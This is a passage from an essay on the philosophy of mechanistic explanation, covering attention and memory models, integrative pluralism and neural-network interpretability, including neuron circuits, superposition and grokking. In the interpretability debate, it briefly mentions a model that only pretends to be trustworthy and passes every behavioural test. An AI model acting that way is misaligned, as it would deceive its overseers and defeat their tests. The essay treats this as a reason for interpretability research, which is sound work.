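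Psychologists wanted to explain how people follow one voice in a noisy room. In 1958 Donald Broadbent proposed that sounds enter a short-term store, and that a filter then passes one stream to a channel of limited capacity. In 1960 Anne Treisman proposed that the filter weakens the other streams without blocking them, since people notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. In 1977 Shiffrin and Schneider added a separate route for deliberate, controlled processing. Each change accounted for new experimental results, but for decades nobody tried to find out how the filter physically worked.

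Stinson concludes that the two kinds of model systematically include and leave out different kinds of information. A sketch of a mechanism shows parts and what they do, while Broadbent's chart shows where information goes. Decades of improvements by psychologists produced a better chart of the same kind.

Models of memory differ in the same way and also conflict. Psychologists distinguish encoding, storage and retrieval, and separate short-term from long-term memory. After the case of H.M., researchers searched the hippocampus for parts that carry out each of these functions, but they had little success, and recordings from rats revealed place cells instead. Later evidence suggested that encoding and retrieval may not be distinct operations in the brain, and that short-term and long-term memory rely on some of the same areas.

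Psychologists kept their model anyway, and it continued to be useful. For example, patients often forget what their therapists tell them, so one group of clinical researchers used the model, in which a temporary store holds about four chunks, to recommend grouping the advice into meaningful chunks. Neuroscientists kept the vocabulary. Some looked for the molecules behind short-term memory in fruit flies, without expecting to find a part of the fly's brain that corresponds to the psychologists' short-term store.

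To Stinson, the result looks less like Craver's mosaic than like an old coat with many overlapping patches. Research on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, provides an example of such overlap. One model explains the spacing by the connections between neighboring cells, and another by interfering rhythms inside each cell. The researchers who proposed the rhythm model suggested that the connections might still help keep the grids stable and aligned. Both models may therefore describe real causes, although they list different parts and have different boundaries.

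### Sketches that await detail

Mechanists such as Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver, who replied to this view in 2011, argued that psychological models are incomplete sketches of neural mechanisms. A box labeled "filter" is a placeholder, and neuroscientists will eventually specify which parts of the brain do the filtering. If they discover that encoding and retrieval are one process, psychologists will have to redraw the boxes. On this account, the decades of work on Broadbent's model were an early stage in a long effort to identify the neural mechanisms.

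In 2003 Schneider and a colleague did try to complete the sketch by matching the boxes of a later attention model to regions active in brain scans. But almost any two tasks produce some difference in brain activity, so a scan will usually show active spots whether or not the brain has a part that corresponds to the box. Stinson also complains that Piccinini and Craver gave no example of a psychological model that neuroscientists had successfully filled in.

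The two sides partly agree. Stinson accepts that among psychological models that are equally good in other respects, psychologists should prefer the one that best matches the brain. In that case, neural findings act as constraints in Craver's sense. The two sides disagree about whether neural findings can overrule a model that psychological experiments support.

That depends on which claim they are supposed to overrule. The claim that people remember more when they group items into chunks is about performance, and psychologists can test it without a scanner. Neuroscientists can refute the claim that the brain has separate parts for encoding and retrieval, because it is about components. A mechanist can reject the second claim and keep using the model for the first. But then the model is more than an incomplete sketch, because it explains something even though its boxes do not correspond to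 separate parts.

Stinson would still call this a mechanistic explanation, one that appeals to a *generic mechanism*, which many systems share whatever they are made of. For instance, a system that has to send a lot of information through a narrow channel will develop a bottleneck, whether it consists of neurons or telephone lines. This brings Stinson close to Levy's pattern view, and it means pluralists do not have to give up on mechanisms.

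### Combining models one case at a time

*Why integrative pluralism?*, by the philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell, gives a more general reason to expect partial models. A causal model usually describes what one cause would do if nothing interfered. Models of different causes do not contradict one another, because each describes only its own cause. But most real events have several causes, so scientists have to combine models to explain any particular event.

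Her main example is the division of labor in insect colonies. In both ants and honeybees, an individual's work varies with its age, experience and surroundings. One model explains the division of labor by genetic differences between workers. This can help explain honeybee colonies, but it often won't apply to ants, because most ant colonies have very little genetic diversity. Biologists have, however, found one ant species with nearly as much diversity as honeybees. Mitchell concludes that there is one correct combination of models for honeybees and another for leaf-cutting ants, but probably no robust general theory that covers both.

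*The landscape of integrative pluralism* (Mitchell, 2023) applies the same reasoning to protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on its working shape. Physicists model the energy of the different shapes and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe the water more realistically but leave out the other molecules in a cell. Biologists include those molecules, some of which help proteins fold. The models are compatible, but nobody can translate one into another, because each represents something the others omit. A protein can therefore consist entirely of physical matter without physicists having a complete theory of it.

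How scientists combine models depends on the causes involved:

- *Mechanical rules* work for causes that simply add up. Forces of 3 and 4 newtons at right angles combine to give 5 newtons, since √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- *Local theoretical unification* joins several causes in one model of limited scope. Some ecologists explained the makeup of a food web by predators, and others explained it by the supply of nutrients. A later model included both.
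- *Concrete integration* brings together whatever matters in a single complicated case.

Lake Erie is Mitchell's example of concrete integration. Researchers wanted to know how invading zebra mussels, falling phosphorus levels, toxic pollution and fishing together affect the lake's fish. Their model included 17 groups of fish, five groups of microscopic algae and several forms of phosphorus. It also had to track conditions in different parts of the lake, because living things do not respond proportionally to light, temperature and nutrients. Suppose algae grow with the square of the light they receive, and half the lake gets 0 units of light and the other half 10. The average growth is (0 + 100)/2 = 50. A model that used the average light, 5 units, would give only 25. A modeler could reuse parts of this work for another lake but would have to check every part again.

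### Where Mitchell and Craver part

Mitchell and Craver both deny that the findings of higher-level sciences have to follow from one basic theory, but they want fields to work together. Some biologists ask how a behavior evolved, what it is good for, how it develops in an individual and what triggers it, and treat the answers as independent. Mitchell rejects this separation because the processes behind the answers can affect each other. In one of Mitchell's cases, which Brigandt describes in *Integration in Biology*, models of self-organization show which kinds of insect colony can develop at all, and natural selection can act only on those. A finding about development thus rules out some explanations of evolution, which is what Craver means by a constraint.

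Craver thinks that explaining a case produces one multilevel description, whereas Mitchell thinks the models remain separate and partial, and may not form a neat hierarchy of parts within wholes. She accepts reduction and unification where they work, and expects "islands of local unification", but she opposes treating either as the only way to understand a phenomenon. Mitchell and Dietrich (2006), in *Integration without unification*, similarly argue that biologists can integrate explanations even though the study of molecular evolution has fragmented the unified theory of evolution that earlier biologists hoped for.

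The ants and bees are weak evidence against Craver, because he could accept one mosaic for bees and another for ants. Systems that reorganize themselves are a bigger problem for him. When biologists disable a gene, for example, the animal often develops normally. Sometimes a spare copy of the gene takes over, but Mitchell describes another possibility, in which the remaining genes interact in a new way to produce the normal trait. The experiment then changes the mechanism it was supposed to reveal. Craver could describe each arrangement separately, but this becomes impractical if a system has very many of them.

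Other pluralists think Mitchell asks for too much integration. Deulofeu and Suárez argue in *Pluralism and Complexity Without Integration?* (2023) that combining models is sometimes impossible and sometimes undesirable, for example when a research community wants an explanation that leaves out lower-level details on purpose. The point about desirability is fair, but it concerns what researchers want to know, and two models can constrain each other even if the people using them don't care how.

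### How often neuroscientists integrate their results

All these arguments are about what scientists could achieve. In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Bickle (2021) looks at what neuroscientists actually do and finds that real integration across their fields is still rare. He developed the "ruthless" reductionism described earlier, so he does not come from a pluralist background.

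He discusses research by Sheena Josselyn and colleagues, who used a virus to raise the level of CREB in about 15% of the neurons in a part of the mouse amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Learning to fear a particular tone normally involves about 25% of the neurons there. Neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as untreated ones to be active when the mice recalled the tone, while neurons with a defective form of CREB were only one-twelfth as likely. In a later experiment, researchers killed the neurons with extra CREB after the mice had learned, and the fear memory disappeared. Killing a similar number of neurons at random did not have this effect.

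Bickle reads these experiments as linking molecules directly to behavior, but a mechanist could point out that they show *which cells* join a memory.

He gives mostly institutional reasons for the general lack of integration. In the United States, researchers who study molecules and cells often work on medical campuses and get their money from the National Institutes of Health. Those who study cognition and brain systems are more often on academic campuses and apply to the National Science Foundation or private funders. The *Journal of Neuroscience* divides its papers into five sections, each with its own editors and reviewers. Even in joint projects, such as developing a drug, each specialist usually has a narrow task. Most neuroscientists therefore spend their working days with people who have similar training and interests.

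Bickle supports this with observations about the profession and does not count how many studies integrate results from several fields. If he is right, mosaic unity describes an ambition of neuroscientists better than the present state of their field. His reasons do not show that the pieces could never fit, since universities could put the two groups in the same building, but Stinson's and Mitchell's reasons would still apply if they did.

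### A full explanation or useful tools

People who study artificial networks have fewer of these institutional problems, because one team can often examine a model's training, activations and behavior. They still disagree about how complete an explanation to aim for. Simon and colleagues note that some interpretability researchers want a full explanatory science of trained networks, while others want tools for particular problems.

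Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pragmatic side in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Disappointed by its progress in reverse-engineering networks, the team decided to work more directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It recommended trying simple methods first and measuring success on a concrete task, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

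An experiment the team ran earlier that year helps to explain the change. The researchers compared features from sparse autoencoders with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe uses labeled examples to find a useful direction in activation space. The probe worked better on unfamiliar kinds of request, although it doesn't break the network's activations down into features. This is good evidence about which tool to use for that task, but much weaker evidence about whether a full explanation is possible, because another way of finding features might do better.

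Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the other side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued mainly that researchers sometimes cannot tell two explanations apart from behavior alone. A trustworthy model and one only pretending to be trustworthy may give the same answers in every test, and knowing the mechanism could reveal the difference. As evidence of progress, Gao noted that he and his colleagues had trained small language models in which most weights were zero and had found simple circuits in them for tasks such as choosing the closing quotation mark for a piece of text. But such models take far more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, so it is unclear how far the method will extend.

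The pragmatists do not have to be pluralists. They can believe that a complete explanation exists and still think that looking for it is a poor use of the next few years. Deulofeu and Suárez retell an example of Mitchell's that shows why this can be reasonable. Draining the swamps where mosquitoes breed may be enough to get rid of malaria in an area, even without understanding the genetics of resistance to the disease.

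Practical problems can also bring findings together. Brigandt argues that a complex problem can determine which fields need to contribute and how their contributions connect, and that medical and environmental aims deserve more attention as motives for integration. Finding out why a chatbot gives dangerous advice might require evidence about its training data, circuits and behavior. But a team that only needs to block the advice could train a probe to detect it. The probe might work very well without providing evidence for or against any explanation of the advice. Many such tools would be useful, but they would not give the field Craver's mosaic or Mitchell's integrated explanations of particular cases.

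## Do neural networks have levels of mechanism?

Levels of mechanism matter more to the mosaic view than to its rivals. Craver expects much of a science's unity to come from findings about parts constraining explanations of wholes, and vice versa. If features, circuits, training dynamics and behavior are not related in this way, the people who study them will need some other kind of unity. Levy's patterns, by contrast, could recur in networks without levels, and Mitchell expects separate models that need not be related as part to whole.

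Craver's *Levels* (2015) gives three questions to ask about any proposed ordering of levels, including one that puts the four items in a stack with behavior at the top: what kinds of thing it contains, what makes one thing higher than another, and what puts two things at the same level. The four items differ in kind. A circuit is a set of parts, behavior is something the whole network does, and training dynamics are changes over time. In levels of mechanism, one thing is lower than another only if it is a component of that other thing, so each link between the items needs its own test.

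A network's layers are not levels in this sense, although people call the later ones "higher". Neuroscientists also call some visual areas "higher", and Povich and Craver point out that these areas are merely further along the causal pathway. Similarly, layer 23 of a language model receives signals from layer 4 but is not made of it. A change of scale also does not by itself change the kind of explanation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) treats levels of neural organization as independent of levels of explanation like Marr's, so a researcher who moves from one neuron to a group of neurons has not necessarily moved from the implementation to the algorithm.

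### Behavior and the circuit that produces it

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". The model's "behavior" could mean the answer or the whole process that leads from the question to the answer. Povich and Craver find the same ambiguity in descriptions of LTP, which can refer to the strengthening process or to the strengthened synapse. The activity of a neuron that helped produce the word "Austin" is only an earlier cause of that word, but it is part of the process of answering, so the activity and the process can be at different levels.

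Behavior, understood as a process, is therefore both the phenomenon and the top level of its mechanism. A benchmark score is only evidence about the phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think interpretability researchers underuse such evidence. They argue that careful behavioral studies can narrow down the possible algorithms by mapping odd cases and patterns of breakdown. This is their reply to the contrast researchers often draw between "inner" and behavioral methods, on the grounds that many algorithms can produce the same outputs.

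A circuit is not necessarily a level between features and behavior. If it includes everything in the network that produces the answer, then describing how the circuit works is describing how the network answers, in terms of its parts. Like Marr's levels, these are two descriptions of the same thing. A smaller group of neurons with its own function, such as inferring Texas from Dallas, would be a real intermediate component.

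### Is a feature a component of a circuit?

Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model and for what it represents. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the second its *content*, such as Texas. If a feature is the property that the network represents, it is not inside the network, so only its vehicle can be a component of a circuit.

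By Craver's usual test, altering the vehicle should change the behavior, and evoking the behavior should change the vehicle. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ranked neurons by a score that in effect combines the two directions. They gave an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for different verbs. For each neuron they calculated

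score = (*a* − *a*′) × *g*,

where *a* is its activation on the original opening, *a*′ is its activation on the altered one, and *g* is how fast the model's preference for the right verb grows with the activation. They estimated *g* with a simplified version of the network. Three invented neurons show how the score works.

| Neuron | *a* − *a*′ | *g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to plural subjects and affects the verb | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
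| Responds to plural subjects but does not affect the verb | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb but has the same activation for both openings | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The neuron in the last row is like the walls around a piston. It may be necessary, but it never changes, so the score doesn't reflect its role.

Arora and colleagues then intervened on the original network. They kept the highest-ranked neurons and set all the others to their average activations. If *m* is the strength of the preference for the right verb, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

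(*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with everything − *m* with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. To take invented numbers, if *m* is 6 for the full network, 1 with nothing and 5.5 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5/5 = 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving everything else alone. The same formula should then give a result near zero. With about 200 neurons, the circuit came close to perfect on both measures.

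*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares interventions of this kind to studies of brain damage. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) call such evidence only prima facie, because the damaged part might be a background condition, such as a power supply, rather than a component. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average reduces this risk, because a neuron that contributes the same amount to every sentence will continue to do so.

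For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores in the chat version of the model. They picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". When they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capital of a different state.

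This is good evidence that the "Texas" cluster is a component, though only for a single question. The "state" cluster may have a backup, so failing the test does not show that it is irrelevant. The larger multipliers may also push neurons beyond their normal range, which would violate the matching condition that Craver and colleagues added to the test.

Other researchers have worked from the top down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a privileged set of internal representations that a model can report and use in reasoning, and that instructions can influence. When they told a model to think about citrus fruits while it copied unrelated text, representations of related words such as "orange" appeared in its middle layers, though not in the copied text. When they swapped one of these representations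 for another, the model reported a different thought.

According to Craver and Bechtel, such experiments work in both directions because changing a whole means changing at least some of its parts. Here the instruction causes changes in some neurons, which then cause changes in others.

### Training is the network's history

Training dynamics fail the same test. If an engineer copies a model's weights to a new computer and deletes every record of how the model learned them, the copy will answer questions with the same circuits, yet no step of the training is part of it. The network depends on its training as an effect depends on its cause. Different training would have produced a different network, but changing the finished network cannot alter the training that produced it.

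Povich and Craver distinguish constitutive explanations, which describe what happens inside a phenomenon, from etiological ones, which describe what came before it. Circuits explain a model's answer constitutively, and training explains the circuits etiologically. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) gives an example from the interpretability company Goodfire. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. Its history explains the combination, but only etiologically, because the earlier versions of the neuron are not components of the present one.

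The same goes for fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model further on new data. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This may help explain why the new behavior takes the form it does. In Craver and Darden's terms, this is intertemporal rather than interlevel integration.

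Simon and colleagues write that learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability study the same system at different levels of abstraction. This is compatible with the discussion above, because levels of abstraction are different from levels of composition.

If the phenomenon is *learning*, the ranking changes. Each training step includes running the network on some examples, so its behavior on those examples is a component of the step and at a lower level than training. The two rankings are compatible because levels of mechanism hold only within one mechanism, and learning has a different mechanism from answering a question.

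### Neurons or directions

Even if a circuit has components, researchers disagree about what they are. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across many neurons. By 2024 researchers had trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one middle layer of a commercial language model.

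Directions are awkward parts because they can overlap. For example, two features in a layer with two neurons might have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Strengthening the first feature by 1 adds 0.6 to one neuron and 0.8 to the other. This raises the strength of the second feature by 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so an experimenter can hardly change one feature without changing the other. In a layer with thousands of neurons, many directions can be nearly at right angles, which keeps the overlap small. But some overlap is unavoidable when a network has more features than neurons.

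In 2026, several teams returned to studying neurons in the transformer's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later layers read. Arora and colleagues showed that much of the earlier pessimism about neurons came from the choice of what to measure. When they used the neurons' own activations instead of the layer's combined output, circuits became about a hundred times smaller. With a better scoring method, neuron circuits were as small and faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features.

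Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. They had found a feature for cars that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed later neurons would recover it from that combination, but none do. The image model's last layer had also seemed incoherent, but after architectural improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

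Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate halves. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron is more likely to count as having one job if "boat" and "steam engine" are both treated as parts of a job about the *Titanic*.

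*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer measurements from a related model that sends each piece of text to a few specialized groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test is rather easy because a description that only got the topic right would often pass. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

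In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not include the name.

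In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They counted occasions, not neurons, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have only one job. But looking at what neurons contribute is the right approach for levels of mechanism. A component is a part that contributes to what the whole does, so its effects matter more than whether its inputs look alike to us. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact. A neuron can therefore have a clear role without being the only part that performs it.

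*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), suggests that the success is less complete. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

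| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%, if we count an always-on expert that they left untouched. The neurons may still be intelligible, but a list of them may be far too long to serve as an explanation. Arora and colleagues say the same of their own circuits and want principled ways to group neurons into clusters.

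### Choosing the phenomenon first

Williams and colleagues think the dispute rests partly on the mistaken assumption that a network has One True Decomposition into parts. Biologists explain an organism by its organs, its cells or its molecules, depending on what they want to know, and none of these is the uniquely mechanistic choice. So two ways of dividing up a network can disagree without either being wrong. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

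Practical results fit this advice, since the best unit for one purpose need not be the best for another. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

The choice of phenomenon is a better guide to what counts as a component than usefulness, which is not enough on its own. In Craver's account, that choice comes before the search for parts. The "Texas" cluster belongs to the mechanism if the phenomenon is that the model answers "Austin" to the question about Dallas. If the phenomenon is the general ability to name state capitals, that cluster matters only for some questions, while other parts matter for most. Arora and colleagues tested one neuron from the "say a capital" cluster on 50 such questions. Changing its activation alone switched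 the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of them.

Researchers may choose either phenomenon to explain, but they then need experiments to find out which components belong to its mechanism. They can't count the "Texas" neurons as part of the mechanism for naming the capital of Ohio just because it is convenient. Neurons and directions might both be components if a direction turned out to be a group of neurons that work together. A direction that only summarizes the state of a whole layer would be another description of that layer, at the same level.

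### Things that levels leave unranked

Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, objects that mechanistic levels are too local to do what philosophers want from them. Craver's account of spatial memory has four levels, including a molecular level and a level of cells and synapses. But two NMDA receptors in different kinds of neuron are components of different submechanisms, so Craver's definition gives no basis for placing them at the same level. The result is a branching tree with many separate groups of molecules, not four levels. Neuroscientists do not seem to need the levels either. Eronen searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* and found the phrase "cellular level" in less than 3.5% of articles. He would replace levels with the plainer notions of scale and composition.

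Levy mainly criticizes Oppenheim and Putnam's strong notion of levels, and he grants that the mosaic view avoids that notion's problems. Fazekas, in *Flat Mechanisms*, goes further, arguing that the core commitments of mechanistic explanation are incompatible with levels. On his account, a whole is a module among the same interacting units as its parts, and is not at a higher level than they are.

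Eronen's point applies fully to neural networks. A neuron in the "Dallas" cluster and one in the "say a capital" cluster belong to different subgroups, and there is no basis for ranking them by level. No "neuron level" or "circuit level" runs through the whole network, so no community of researchers can specialize in one.

Craver accepts most of this. He says that his view includes no positive account of what it means for two things to be at the same level, and Povich and Craver regard that view as the ordinary concept of levels with its troublesome parts removed. The concession weakens the mosaic view only slightly, because an experimenter who suppresses the "Texas" cluster and sees the answer change needs to know that the cluster is part of what produces the answer, and Eronen's notion of composition covers that.

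### Networks of simple nodes

Povich and Craver themselves raise a harder problem. They write that regular networks of simple nodes have no nearly decomposable structure between the behavior of the whole and the activities of the parts. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. Without such groups, a mechanism has a top and a bottom level but no intermediate levels.

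Povich and Craver draw on the economist Herbert Simon's argument that evolved systems will tend to consist of parts within parts. Simon imagined two watchmakers. One builds each watch in a single operation and loses all the work on it when interrupted. The other makes stable components first, so an interruption undoes only the component in hand. The argument applies poorly to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts the weights together and never sets a finished component aside. Povich and Craver add that modular systems withstand random damage better, but a network that runs on reliable computers gains little from that.

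We therefore need experiments to find out whether trained networks have intermediate levels. A transformer's layout is regular, but training gives its connections very different strengths, and groups could form that are not visible in the layout. The suppression of the "Texas" cluster is some evidence that such groups do form. The model no longer identified the state but still named a capital, so one group seems to have kept working when another failed.

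But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons in those clusters by hand from 257, and grouped them by the meaning of their descriptions, not by how strongly they interact. In the task with verbs, they started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 connections among them, an average of 100 per neuron, to get above 80% faithfulness. They did not test whether these connections fall into separate groups. If the connections do not, the mosaic view could still relate single neurons to behavior, but an explanation of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token might have to list 286,000 parts with no intermediate level between them and the result.

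## Do findings at one level constrain the others?

A network with no intermediate levels could still have a mosaic explanation, as long as findings about its parts narrow down the explanations of what the whole network does, or vice versa. Findings about a circuit and about the network's behavior can constrain each other between levels. A link between a circuit and its training is a constraint across time, because training is the network's history.

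Small networks that learn a kind of addition are a good place to look for both, because researchers have studied their circuits, training and behavior in unusual detail.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. With *p* hours instead of 12, the sum of *a* and *b* is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. For *p* = 7, 3 + 6 gives 2, since 9 is 2 more than 7. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3.

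Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this for *p* = 113 and worked out its method:

1. The network turns *a* into cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and sin(2π*ka*/*p*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with *b*. The frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 go around the circle.
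2. It combines the two points into the point for *a* + *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It compares that point with every possible answer *c* and adds up the results for a few frequencies:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), summed over the frequencies *k*.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 6, the scores are:

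| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1 and 2 | *k* = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest alternatives. Adding a second frequency raises the gap to 1.60, because the waves all peak at the right answer but partly cancel elsewhere.

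The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies. A weighted sum of these five waves explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Deleting any one of the five from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

The network's behavior had already shown that it could not simply be looking up stored pairs, because Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. But this is a weak constraint, since any method that generalizes correctly would produce the same behavior. The waves in the weights made one family of methods much more probable, and the deletions showed that the network's performance depended on those waves. The findings about the parts therefore constrained explanations of the behavior more strongly than the reverse.

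### Why test accuracy rises so late

Alethea Power and co-workers reported in 2022 that networks trained on such tasks sometimes generalize long after they have memorized the training data. They called this *grokking*. In Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, the network quickly got the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

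The accuracy curve alone can't rule out that the network might have found the rule by luck. One suggestion was that training wanders at random among weights that fit the training data until it reaches some that generalize. Because the researchers knew the circuit, they could test this by calculating two new losses on saved versions of the network. The *restricted* loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the scores, so it measures how well the circuit works by itself. The *excluded* loss deletes those frequencies and measures how well the network can still answer the training pairs.

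| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss both fell, so the network was not yet relying on the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

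The circuit had been growing for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose, which is strong evidence against the idea that the network found it late and by luck. During those epochs, what was left of the memorized solution interfered with the network's answers to unseen pairs. A finding about the finished circuit thus narrowed down the explanations of how the network had learned. But the researchers could calculate the two losses only because they already knew which frequencies the network would end up using, and they acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when grokking would happen.

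The shrinking weights suggested an explanation for the timing. Nanda and colleagues used *weight decay*, which pulled every weight toward zero by 0.1% at each training step, so a weight that nothing else acted on would halve in about 700 steps. Fourier multiplication needs smaller weights than memorization, so weight decay favors it once both fit the training data. The network did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, and with less weight decay, grokking took much longer.

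Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, turned this clue into a quantitative theory. In linear models, the weights can change in some directions without affecting any of the training answers. The training data exert no pull in those directions, so only weight decay removes whatever random values the weights started with. Until it does, the leftovers cause errors on new inputs. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to

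(1 − *β*) / (*ηλ*),

where *β* is the momentum (how much of each update carries over into the next), *η* the learning rate and *λ* the strength of weight decay. With *β* = 0.9, *η* = 0.01 and *λ* = 0.001, this is 10,000 steps, and doubling the weight decay reduces it to 5,000. Kim also trained networks on modular addition, and their delays followed the predicted scaling.

This counts in favor of the single-theory view, because the same law covers linear models that have no Fourier circuit. But the law does not describe what the network learns during the delay. Weight decay may also affect what it learns, since *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that the Fourier structure forms only if weight decay passes a threshold.

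### The Clock and the Pizza

It soon became less certain how the network combines its two inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock and reported that some similar networks use another one, the Pizza. A Pizza network places both numbers on the circle but then takes the point halfway between them. For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the center, and the network works out which line it is on. Each frequency contributes

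|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first makes the Pizza's score also depend on how far apart the two numbers are. For *p* = 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 equal 2. With *k* = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 1 for the first sum and only 0.22 for the second. The second score is low because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the center. With *k* = 2 they are neighbors, and the score is 0.90. A Pizza network can therefore use one frequency to compensate for low scores at another.

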